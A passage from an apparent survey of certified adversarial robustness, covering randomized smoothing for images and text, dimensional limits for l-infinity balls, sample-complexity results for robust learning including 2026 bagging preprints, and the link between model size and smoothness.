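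$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any other classifier keeps at least as many votes.

The argument assumes nothing about the network, so the network can have any size or design. The guaranteed radius can't be made larger without knowing more about the network than its vote share, because a network with that flat boundary fails just outside the radius.

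Training on random noise did almost nothing for the networks of Goodfellow and colleagues. Noise helps here because it is still added when the model is in use. The guarantee applies only to the vote, and the underlying network may be as fragile as ever at any single point. The noise is also far larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with $\sigma=0.25$ has a typical Euclidean length of about 97, compared with a certified radius of 0.57. Athalye and colleagues broke earlier randomised defences by averaging over the noise, but that does not help an attacker here because the proof is already about the average.

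### What the votes cost

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, with one graphics processor. They certified only 500 ImageNet images, which takes about 15 hours at that speed. Classifying an image without a certificate is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of ImageNet images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also make it abstain by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius that leaves the vote almost tied.

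The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower limit $p$ is only about 0.99993, and the radius is about $3.8\sigma$. A million unanimous votes would raise this to about $4.35\sigma$. Larger radii therefore need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, 49% of images had a certificate at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44% as the noise level rose from 0.25 to 1.

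This was still a large advance, since no other certified method had worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. On CIFAR-10, smoothing also did better than an improved version of Wong and Kolter's method at all but the smallest Euclidean radii, even when both used the same small network design. Cohen and colleagues attributed this to the older method's training, which pushes many of the network's weights to zero. Their own network only had to classify noisy pictures well.

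### Ready-made denoisers

That requirement turns robustness into a task that ordinary machine learning is good at. Denoised smoothing splits the task into two steps, first removing the noise and then classifying the cleaned picture. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did both steps with existing models and no further training. Their denoiser was a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by reconstructing pictures from noisy versions.

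A diffusion model expects a picture that has been dimmed as well as made noisy, in the form $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\cdot\text{noise}$, where $\alpha$ falls from step to step. Dividing by $\sqrt\alpha$ shows that this matches smoothing noise of level $\sigma$ at the step where

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

For $\sigma=0.5$ this is the step with $\alpha=0.8$. The method adds the noise, rescales the picture, runs the denoiser once and passes the result to the classifier. Running the generator's usual sequence of many small steps gave sharper pictures but lower accuracy, because it added details that weren't in the original.

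| Euclidean radius on ImageNet | Certified, trained on noise (unaltered) | Certified, ready-made denoiser (unaltered) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

The first column of results is from Cohen and colleagues, and the second is from Carlini and colleagues. The best earlier certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 57%. At radius 3 the denoiser has little advantage, and another method had already reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when a picture is very noisy, the denoiser fills in features of the wrong class.

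Part of the improvement comes from extra data, as the classifier had learned from a larger collection of pictures. A classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and then adjusted to denoised pictures had a certified accuracy of 63.8% at radius 0.5, compared with 65.5% for a larger classifier with extra data and the same adjustment. So on CIFAR-10, at least, most of the result doesn't depend on the extra data.

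### Why the radius shrinks for l-infinity balls

Smoothing runs into trouble with the l-infinity ball, for the same reason as networks with a Euclidean Lipschitz limit. Changing all $d$ pixel values by $\epsilon$ moves an image by $\epsilon\sqrt d$, so a certificate with Euclidean radius $R$ covers an l-infinity ball of radius only

$$\epsilon=\frac{R}{\sqrt d}.$$

The radius of 0.57 in the worked example allows about 2.6 levels per value on CIFAR-10, and less than half a level on ImageNet.

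Random noise and voting can still be the better method for small balls. A limit of 2 levels on CIFAR-10 needs a Euclidean radius of 0.43, so the 65.5% that Carlini and colleagues certified at 0.5 also holds at 2 levels. That's higher than the 60.5% that Mirman and colleagues gave as the best certified accuracy in 2021. On ImageNet, 1 level needs a radius of 1.52, and the best method in the comparison by Carlini and colleagues certified just under 40% of pictures at 1.5. Interval bound propagation certified about 6% at 1 level, on much smaller pictures.

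But at the usual 8 levels, the required radius is 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, guaranteeing a radius of 12.2 requires noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of at least 3.2, which is more than three times the whole range from black to white.

Gaussian noise suits Euclidean balls, so another kind of noise might suit l-infinity balls better. Matching the noise to the set sometimes works for other sets. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker limited by the sum of the absolute changes. Replacing the Laplace noise of earlier work with uniform noise raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 48% to 55% at a radius of 0.5, and from 14% to 25% at a radius of 4.

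For l-infinity balls, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, gave a short argument against this hope. Suppose that the noise in each coordinate is independent, symmetric and continuous, with standard deviation $\sigma$, but otherwise of any shape. Consider a classifier that looks only at the sum of all the coordinates and switches class when the noise pushes this sum up by more than $s$. The random contributions mostly cancel, so their sum $S$ has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt d$. If the original class gets a share $p$ of the votes, Chebyshev's inequality gives

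$$1-p=\Pr(S>s)\le\frac{d\sigma^2}{2s^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\le\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{2(1-p)}}.$$

The attacker adds $\epsilon$ to every coordinate. These changes don't cancel, and they move the sum by $\epsilon d$, which overturns the vote once $\epsilon d>s$. A certificate that holds for every classifier has to hold for this one too, so it can't go beyond

$$\epsilon\le\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(1-p)\,d}}.$$

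With $p=0.99$ this limit is $7.1\sigma/\sqrt d$, while Gaussian noise gives $2.3\sigma/\sqrt d$. Better noise could improve the radius by a factor of about three at this vote share, but it can't remove the $\sqrt d$. The same $\sqrt d$ made random training examples much weaker than worst-case ones for a linear classifier with equal weights.

Making the noise in different coordinates dependent doesn't help either. A guarantee for every network requires noise that looks nearly the same after any allowed shift, because otherwise some network could detect the shift and change its vote. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that for l-infinity balls of a fixed size, the variance of such noise must grow in proportion to $d$ in at least 99% of the coordinates. The paper concludes that Gaussian smoothing followed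 by division by $\sqrt d$ is almost optimal.

Yang and colleagues proved a still more general limit that holds even if the noise distribution changes arbitrarily from one image to the next. They assume only that some classifier can still distinguish distant images after smoothing, since otherwise the model would be useless.

These limits are on the radius for a given amount of noise, but larger images can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that at the same noise level, an image is much easier to recognise at 224 by 224 pixels than at 56 by 56. If the larger image simply repeats each pixel, averaging the copies removes the extra noise, so $\sigma$ can grow with $\sqrt d$ and the l-infinity radius needn't shrink. Real images have some of this redundancy. But experiments on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly use noise levels between 0.25 and 1, even though $\sqrt d$ is seven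 times larger for ImageNet.

Yang and colleagues suggest that using more information about the network than its vote share could overcome this barrier. One such method exists, but they report that it takes about 100 times as long. Smoothing is also attractive partly because it doesn't depend on the network's design, but the impossibility proofs rely on that independence, so learning more about the network means giving some of it up.

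### Voting over altered texts

For text, random word replacement can take the place of Gaussian noise, which makes no sense for words. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) covers an attacker who may replace every word in a text with a listed synonym. Each word also has a longer sampling list. The method draws each word at random from its sampling list to make copies of the text, then takes a vote over the model's predictions on those copies.

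When the attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the model draws from the synonym's list instead. Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of entries that word $i$'s list has in common with the list of any of its synonyms. No set of replacements can then change any class's vote share by more than

$$q=1-\prod_i q_i,$$

so the text is safe if the correct class leads the runner-up by more than $2q$. Suppose that 20 words have synonyms and each overlap is 99%. Then $q$ is 0.18, and with two classes the correct one needs just over 68% of the votes. With overlaps of 95%, $q$ is 0.64 and no vote is large enough.

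Ye and colleagues get large overlaps between sampling lists by linking words through chains of synonyms. If a group of linked words has fewer than 100 members, all of them share one list, so replacing one with another has no effect on the vote. In larger groups, each word's list contains only its 100 nearest members, and these lists partly overlap.

Certified accuracy depends heavily on the length of the list. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, a convolutional network limited to 20 words had 88.47% accuracy on unaltered reviews and 65.58% certified accuracy. These figures were 88.09% and 81.16% with 100 words, and 67.54% and 65.13% with 1,000 words. The method also works with BERT, a large pretrained language model too deep for useful interval bounds, where it reached 87.35% certified accuracy. An undefended BERT classified 91% of unaltered reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under a word-substitution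 attack.

These results depend heavily on the synonym lists. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested SAFER with the more demanding lists of Jia and colleagues, and its certified accuracy on IMDB was 69.20%. They explain that the chains connect many words with unrelated meanings, so the random copies lose much of the original sense. SAFER's accuracy under a strong attack was also 69.20%. If both figures are for the same reviews, this is its exact robust accuracy, and better proofs would not raise it.

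Other kinds of noise cover attackers who aren't restricted to synonyms. RanMASK, by Zeng and colleagues (2021), masks words at random. This can protect against replacing a limited number of words with any words at all, because a replaced word doesn't affect the copies that hide it. If an attacker changes two words of a 100-word text and each copy shows only 10 words, both changes are hidden in 81% of the copies, so the vote can move by at most 19 percentage points. Changing five words can move it by 42 points, and changing seven can move it by more than 50, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. The classifier also has to work from a tenth of the text, which is probably easier when recognising a topic than when following an argument.

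Masking keeps every word in its place, so inserting a single word shifts the rest of the text and can change every copy. RS-Del, by Huang and colleagues (2023), deletes words or other symbols instead, so its guarantee also covers insertions and deletions. If the model deletes each word with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, it removes an inserted word with that probability, leaving the same random text as before. The same holds for a deleted or replaced word, so $r$ edits can move the vote by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. Even for a unanimous vote, this bound guarantees robustness to at most six edits when the model deletes 90% of the words, or 13 when it deletes 95%.

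### Adding noise inside the model

CISS, a method from Zhao and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to a vector inside the model. A small network called the encoder turns the text into this vector, $s(x)$. A BERT classifier labels many noisy versions of it, and the most common label is the output. The formula of Cohen and colleagues then gives a radius $R$ within which $s(x)$ can move without changing that output.

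To apply this to word substitutions, one must know how far an attacker can move the vector. CISS uses interval bound propagation on the encoder to find an upper limit $\hat R$ on that distance over all permitted substitutions. The text is safe if $\hat R\le R$. The guarantee therefore requires analyzing the inside of a network, but only the shallow encoder, where the intervals are still reasonably narrow. BERT comes after the noise, so it can be any depth.

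Training lowers $\hat R$ while raising $R$, so the encoder learns to keep synonyms close. This gives CISS an advantage over adding noise to raw inputs, where nothing can bring the perturbed versions closer together. The noise level hardly affects certified accuracy, presumably because the encoder can rescale its output. On Yelp, a customer review dataset, certified accuracy stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% as $\sigma$ went from 0.5 to 4.

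| Certified accuracy with the lists of Jia and colleagues | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 68.60% | 83.81% |
| SAFER | 69.20% | 80.63% |
| CISS | 76.45% | 90.58% |

CISS had an accuracy under attack of 78.29% on IMDB and 91.72% on Yelp. The guaranteed accuracy of these models cannot be higher than that, and the guarantees are within two points of it.

Zhao and colleagues present CISS as a defence against language attacks in general, but their proof covers only word substitutions, because they calculate $\hat R$ only for those. When they combined substitutions with changes to sentence structure, or with inserted and deleted words, accuracy under attack was about 74% on IMDB and 80–84% on Yelp.

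## Does robustness need more data or a different learning rule?

A network can withstand attacks on nearly all of its training images and still fail on many new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent until it classified almost every perturbed training image correctly. Its accuracy on perturbed test images was 47%, about 50 percentage points lower. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so its ability to recognise objects carried over to new images much better than its robustness did. The same procedure on MNIST gave about 90% accuracy under attack, with only a small gap between training and test digits.

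The large gap on CIFAR-10 is hard to attribute to the search for perturbations or the size of the network, because both were good enough to fit the training set under PGD attack.

Training for longer can widen the gap. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter studied this in 2020 as robust overfitting. As Hanneke and Shaeiri describe it, continued adversarial training can keep lowering the robust loss on the training data while robustness on new data gets worse. This differs from the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training, where robustness collapses on the training images too. Stopping at the right moment avoids the late decline, but it doesn't make the network more robust on new images than it was at its best point.

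### One example or the square root of the dimension

Schmidt and colleagues asked whether robust learning needs more examples even when the data are as simple as possible. They took two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and drew each input from a Gaussian cloud around $y\theta$:

$$x = y\,\theta+\sigma g,$$

where $g$ is standard Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions, $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$, and $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. They proved that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error on unaltered inputs. The learner uses $w=yx$ as the weights of a linear classifier.

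For example, suppose $d=10{,}000$, every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma=5$. The noise in each coordinate is five times as large as the signal, but there are 10,000 coordinates. The score of a new input averages about 10,000 on the correct side, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier misclassifies fewer than one input in 10,000.

An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to $\epsilon=0.5$ can shift a linear score by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Because the weights come from a single noisy example, their average absolute value is about 4 instead of 1, so the shift is about 20,300, twice the score the attacker has to overturn. The noise in the weights increases the shift without increasing the correct score.

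A robust classifier does exist. With $w=\theta$, the attacker's shift is only 5,000, and the score is still 10,000 with a standard deviation of 500. The learner can approach this classifier by averaging $yx$ over several examples, which cancels some of the noise in the weights:

| Examples averaged | Average score before attack | Attacker's shift | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | almost 100% |
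| 4 | 10,000 | 10,800 | about 70% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | under 1% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 5,800 | almost none |

With $n$ examples, the noise in each weight has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The attack fails once this falls below roughly $1/\epsilon$, so $n$ must be about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging succeeds with $n$ of this order.

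They also proved that no other method can do much better. If $n$ is less than a constant times

$$\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

then every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. For this proof, $\theta$ is itself drawn at random from a Gaussian. After seeing the examples, the learner can work out a best estimate $\bar z$ of $\theta$. As far as anyone can tell from the examples, new positive inputs are centred on $\bar z$ and new negative ones on $-\bar z$. With few examples, every coordinate of $\bar z$ is smaller than $\epsilon$. The attacker can then subtract $\bar z$ from positive inputs and add it to negative ones, so that both classes have the same distribution around zero.

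In this argument, the attacker adds the same fixed perturbation to every input of a class without looking at the classifier. This works against all classifiers, so a better search, a larger model or a cleverer learning rule would not help a learner with this little data.

### Data that are easier to make robust

With slightly different data, robust learning needs no extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues also considered inputs whose coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$. Each class has a typical pattern, and each coordinate agrees with it slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary learning. It is also enough for robust learning when an attacker can only change each coordinate by less than 1, because those changes can't flip its sign, and the learner can undo them by replacing every coordinate with its sign. But a learner restricted to linear classifiers still needs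 many more examples, and no number of examples can make it robust to large changes.

MNIST resembles these data because its pixels are mostly black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of their MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, they needed significantly fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the layer alone gave nearly the best robustness known at the time. The original network could have learned these thresholds, and the fixed layer only reduced the range of functions the network could represent. A thresholding layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

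Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of three image datasets. Reaching a given accuracy under attack always took significantly more images than reaching the same accuracy on unaltered ones. This was clearest on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, where accuracy on unaltered images levelled off long before accuracy under attack did. The researchers suggest that CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. The experiments are consistent with this, but they used only PGD training, and another method might achieve higher accuracy under attack with the same number of images.

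### Images without labels

In the Gaussian example, robust learning needs more inputs but hardly any more labels. A classifier trained on one labelled example is almost always right on unaltered inputs. The learner can use this classifier to label 24 more inputs, then average all 25 to get nearly the same robust classifier as in the last row of the table. Unlabelled pictures are much cheaper to collect than labelled ones. Yair Carmon and colleagues, among others, studied robust learning with them in 2019.

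Zekai Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that adding images generated by diffusion models to adversarial training improved robustness. A generator trained only on the original images can't add independent observations of the world, so these gains suggest that adversarial training was not using all the information in those images. The learning rule may therefore be part of the problem.

### The number of perturbations enters through its logarithm

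Learning theorists usually look for guarantees that hold for every data distribution. The learner chooses from a class of classifiers, and the VC dimension $d$ of the class measures how rich it is (from here on, $d$ no longer means the number of coordinates). If some classifier in the class makes no errors, ordinary learning needs on the order of $d/\eta$ examples to get an error below $\eta$, and choosing any classifier in the class that makes no errors on the training set is nearly optimal.

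The robust version of this rule is robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which chooses from the class the classifier with the fewest worst-case errors on the training set. Adversarial training is an attempt to do this. How many examples does RERM need when each perturbation set has at most $k$ members?

One might fear that the answer grows with $k$, since the classifier has to be right on $k$ times as many points. But those points are not $k$ times as informative or as free to vary. Together, $n$ examples have at most $nk$ perturbed versions. A standard result called Sauer's lemma limits the number of ways in which a class of VC dimension $d$ can label that many points to

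$$\left(\frac{e\,nk}{d}\right)^d.$$

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of this count, $d\ln(enk/d)$, so it depends on $k$ only through $\ln k$. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, credits Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour with a bound of this kind for RERM, on the order of $d\log(k)/\eta$ up to smaller factors.

For the median film review of Jia and colleagues, with $10^{31}$ permitted versions, $\ln k$ is about 71. Making the set a thousand times larger adds only 7. For a CIFAR-10 image in which each pixel value can change by up to 8 levels, $\ln k$ is about 8,700, which is large but far smaller than the number of variants, $10^{3780}$. These are upper limits on the extra data needed, and the actual amount may be much lower.

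### A class where the best rule for choosing one classifier fails

The logarithmic bound becomes useless if perturbation sets can be infinite. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that RERM itself can fail in this case. RERM is a proper learner, meaning that it must return a classifier from the class. They constructed a class for which no proper learner can guarantee robustness, even though the class has VC dimension 1, the lowest that leaves anything to learn.

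A small example has three inputs, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, all positive, with perturbation sets that don't overlap. The class has three classifiers, each of which labels every point except one as positive. The misclassified point is in the perturbation set of $x_1$ for classifier A, $x_2$ for B, and $x_3$ for C. Only two of the three inputs occur, and the learner isn't told which two.

Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ occur, so that C is the only robust choice. A learner that has seen only $x_1$ can rule out A, but B and C do equally well on $x_1$. If it picks B, its robust error is 50%. The learner knows the perturbation sets and where each classifier is flawed, but it doesn't know which inputs will turn up later, and every available classifier is flawed near some possible input.

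The full construction has $3m$ inputs, of which only $2m$ occur, and every classifier in the class has flaws in the perturbation sets of exactly $m$ inputs. Montasser and colleagues show that for any rule that chooses a classifier from this class using $m$ examples, there is a set of $2m$ inputs on which the chosen classifier has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some classifier in the class is perfectly robust on those inputs.

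The VC dimension stays at 1 because no two classifiers label the same point negative. Labeling two points in all four ways would require one classifier that is negative on both points and another that is negative on only the first, so both would be negative on the first point.

Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every value of $m$ into a single class for which no fixed number of examples is enough. RERM succeeds on any one of these distributions once the sample is large enough to contain every input that occurs, but across the distributions there is no limit to how large that sample may have to be.

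This construction needs large perturbation sets, because each set must contain a separate flawed point for each of very many classifiers. With $10^{31}$ members per set, the size of a typical review's set, the construction fits only up to about $m=39$ examples. So even in this purpose-built case, proper learners fail with 39 examples but may not fail with a few hundred.

Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any class of neural networks that people use has the same problem. The flaws in their example are isolated points, which seem unlike the errors of a trained network. One way to exclude such cases is to compare the learner with a classifier that is robust on slightly larger perturbation sets than the learner has to handle. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, a version of RERM works in this easier setting under some extra geometric conditions, but proper learning is still impossible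 in general, even for VC dimension 1.

### A vote removes the flaws

Classifiers A, B and C each make errors, but at most one of them is wrong at any point, so their majority vote is always correct. The vote labels every point positive, which is the right answer here, and no single classifier in the class does that.

A learner that returns such a vote is improper. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that improper learning can always succeed if the VC dimension $d$ is finite, whatever the perturbation sets. Their method trained classifiers by RERM on small subsets of the data and combined them by boosting, which picks each new classifier to correct the errors of the earlier ones. But their upper bound on the number of examples needed grew exponentially with $d$, and the method ran RERM on the order of $n^d$ times. With $n=1{,}000$ examples and $d=10$, that is about $10^{30}$ runs.

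In August and September 2026, two preprints brought the number of examples down to that of ordinary learning. Both use bagging, an old method that trains the same kind of model on many random parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Montasser draws examples with replacement from the first part of the training set, with a random cut-off. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep or discard each example on the toss of a coin. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, either vote has a robust error of at most a constant times

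$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The bound does not depend on the perturbation sets at all, so the $\log k$ is gone and the sets may be infinite. Apart from the constant, this is the best possible guarantee even without an adversary.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also cover classes with no perfectly robust classifier. In this case, the vote's robust error is close to the best in the class, again with as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. They use a separate part of the data to choose the share of votes needed for a positive answer, instead of fixing it at one half. Montasser gives a slightly weaker bound for this case, with additional logarithmic factors.

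### The counting proof

In the main step of their proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri assume that some classifier in the class is robustly correct on all $m$ training examples. The learner runs RERM on each of the $2^m$ subsets $A$ of these examples to get a classifier $h_A$, then takes a majority vote among all the $h_A$.

Each example $i$ has a leave-one-out vote, taken among the classifiers trained on subsets that don't contain $i$. Let $q$ be the number of examples $i$ on which this vote makes a robust error. The claim is that $q$ is at most $60d$, however many examples there are.

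Each of these $q$ examples has a perturbation $z_i$ in its set that the vote misclassifies. The proof relies on the fact that if $A$ contains example $i$, then $h_A$ is right at $z_i$, because RERM made it right on the whole perturbation set of $i$. So a classifier that is wrong at $z_i$ must have been trained without $i$.

1. The subsets without $i$ make up half of all subsets. Since the vote among their classifiers is wrong at $z_i$, at least half of those classifiers are wrong there. That is at least a quarter of all $2^m$ classifiers.
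2. This holds for each of the $q$ examples, so on average a classifier is wrong on at least $q/4$ of the chosen perturbations. At least one sixteenth of the classifiers must then be wrong on $q/5$ or more, because otherwise the average could not be that high.
3. By Sauer's lemma, the class can produce at most $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns of right and wrong answers on the $q$ perturbations (if $q$ is at least $d$). Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least $2^m/\big(16(eq/d)^d\big)$ different subsets.
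4. All the subsets that produce this pattern leave out the same $q/5$ or more examples. Only $2^{m-q/5}$ subsets can do that.

Comparing the last two counts gives

$$2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only as a power of $q$, so $q$ can't be large. For $d=1$ and $q=60$, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,610, which is a contradiction. The same happens for every $d$ once $q$ reaches $60d$.

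A left-out example is as good as a fresh one, since all examples come from the same distribution. The expected robust error of the vote is therefore at most $60d/m$. (To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri take a further vote among the classifiers obtained from longer and longer initial parts of the training set.)

The proof doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation sets because it uses only one perturbation per example. This wouldn't work for a single classifier, because an attacker can look for its particular flaw, and a different training set would have produced a different flaw. To fool the vote, one perturbation has to fool half of the classifiers at once. Montasser describes this difference as a change in the order of operations, since with the vote, the average over training sets is taken before the attacker chooses the worst perturbation instead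 of after.

Some classes always have a member that agrees with the vote wherever the majority is large enough, so the learner can replace the vote with that single classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that this increases the number of examples needed by a factor that depends on how large the majority has to be. The class of flawed classifiers has no such member, because none of its classifiers is positive everywhere.

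### How many models must vote?

Training all $2^m$ models is infeasible, but a random selection of them gives nearly the same vote. The number needed depends on the dual VC dimension $d^*$. This swaps the roles of points and classifiers, so it is the largest number of classifiers for which every possible pattern of their answers occurs at some point. The methods in both preprints require on the order of $d^*$ runs of RERM, plus a term for the desired confidence. Hanneke and Shaeiri's method requires this many for each of many initial parts of the training set. Unlike in boosting, the runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

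The dual VC dimension can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$, which is 2,047 for $d=10$, but it is much smaller for many natural classes. For linear classifiers, it is about $d$.

Montasser proved that some classes need this many runs. For every $d$ there are classes with $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$ on which a learner that uses fewer than $d^*$ runs has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, regardless of the number of examples. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote among three classifiers is enough to match the best possible rate.

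The proof gives the learner a class so large that RERM is unlikely to return the perfectly robust classifier. If RERM returns fewer than $d^*$ classifiers, one can divide them into two groups and find two points, one truly positive and one truly negative, such that the first group labels both points positive and the second labels both negative. Because each classifier gives the two points the same label, no combination of their outputs can distinguish the points. Montasser arranges the points at random so that the learner can't recognise them in any other way.

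This lower bound applies to learners that know the class only through the classifiers RERM returns. A learner with more knowledge might do better. In the three-classifier example, anyone who understands the construction can answer "positive" every time.

### How both results can be true

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can need far more data, while the 2026 preprints prove that it needs no more than ordinary learning, apart from a constant. The results compare different things, so they don't conflict.

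The Gaussian data are unusually easy for ordinary learning, which needs only one example. Robust learning on the same data needs on the order of $\sqrt D$ examples, where $D$ is the number of input coordinates. Linear classifiers have a VC dimension of about $D$, so a guarantee for every distribution requires on the order of $D$ examples, with or without an adversary. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and ignoring constants, these numbers are 1, 55 and 3,072. The adversary therefore makes learning from the Gaussian data much harder, but no harder than ordinary learning in the worst case.

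Photographs are one particular kind of data, and ordinary networks learn them from far fewer examples than the worst-case theory requires. Schmidt and colleagues' result is therefore probably the better guide to CIFAR-10, although nobody has shown that photographs behave like Gaussian clouds. The worst-case bounds can't give useful numbers there because the VC dimension $d$ of a modern network can run into the millions. With $m = 50{,}000$ training images, a bound such as $60d/m$ is then far above 100%.

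The theory shows that perturbation sets of any size make the worst case for a given class at most a constant factor harder statistically. If robust learning on some data needs many more examples than ordinary learning, the reason must therefore be how those data interact with the perturbations, not the size of the sets alone.

Training a single network adversarially is approximately proper learning, which can fail according to the 2019 result. A vote among several models can avoid that failure, but it is still subject to the lower bound for Gaussian data, which applies to every learning rule.

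### From RERM to adversarial training

All of the guarantees for votes assume RERM, which adversarial training only approximates in practice. The counting proof requires each classifier to be right on every perturbation of its own training examples. If PGD misses one of these perturbations, a classifier can be wrong at $z_i$ even though it was trained on example $i$, and the count in the last step no longer holds.

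A vote among networks would also be expensive. Each member needs its own adversarial training run, on about half of the images in Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, and Schmidt and colleagues found that robust accuracy falls when there are fewer images. Testing the vote would need care too, because weak attacks have made other combinations of networks look robust. (Randomized smoothing also relies on a vote, but with a single network, so it doesn't average out the accidents of a particular training set.)

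Neither preprint reports an experiment. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest trying bagging with adversarial training to see if it improves robustness on new data or reduces robust overfitting. They also suggest that a vote may work partly because it gives the learner more capacity, as a single larger model would. The two teams worked independently and proved the main bound for perfectly robust classes by different methods, which makes a mistake in it less likely. The sharper bound for other classes depends on Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof alone.

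## Must a robust model be larger or less accurate?

Mądry and colleagues tested whether robustness depends on network size by training a series of networks on MNIST. The smallest had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. Each later network doubled the number of filters and hidden units. The small networks could learn to classify unaltered digits accurately, but when trained with PGD at $\epsilon=0.3$, they assigned every image to the same class. Larger networks did learn with PGD, and their worst-case loss kept falling as their size increased.

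In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) read the model sizes off a graph of these results. Accuracy under attack jumps from roughly 10%, no better than guessing, to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters, and reaches roughly 95% at about 3 million.

There is a plausible geometric reason why a robust model would need to be larger. A straight line may separate two groups of points, but if each point grows into a square (the l-infinity ball in two dimensions), the line may cut through some of the squares. The boundary then has to bend around them, which takes more parameters.

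### Fitting the training data smoothly

Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound on how many parameters smoothness takes. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $p$ the number of parameters and $d$ (once again) the number of input coordinates. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the model's output, using Euclidean distance. They make three assumptions:

- The output depends smoothly on the parameters, and no parameter is enormous.
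- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most inputs. Gaussian clouds and uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres have this property, and the proof also allows mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain some noise, so that even the best predictor has an average squared error of $\sigma^2>0$.

If a model fits the training data with a squared error of at most $\sigma^2-\gamma$, then with high probability

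$$L\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Merely fitting $n$ labels takes about $n$ parameters. At that size, $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt d$, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. To keep $L$ from growing with $d$, the model needs on the order of $nd$ parameters, which for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 is about 150 million.

The idea of the proof is to ask how likely one fixed function is to fit random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. A function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average on nearly all inputs, so it can't be near $+1$ on half of them and near $-1$ on the other half. The chance that it fits all $n$ labels is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants. Among $N$ functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most

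$$N e^{-nd/L^2}.$$

A model with $p$ parameters of limited precision can represent roughly $e^p$ different functions, so $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

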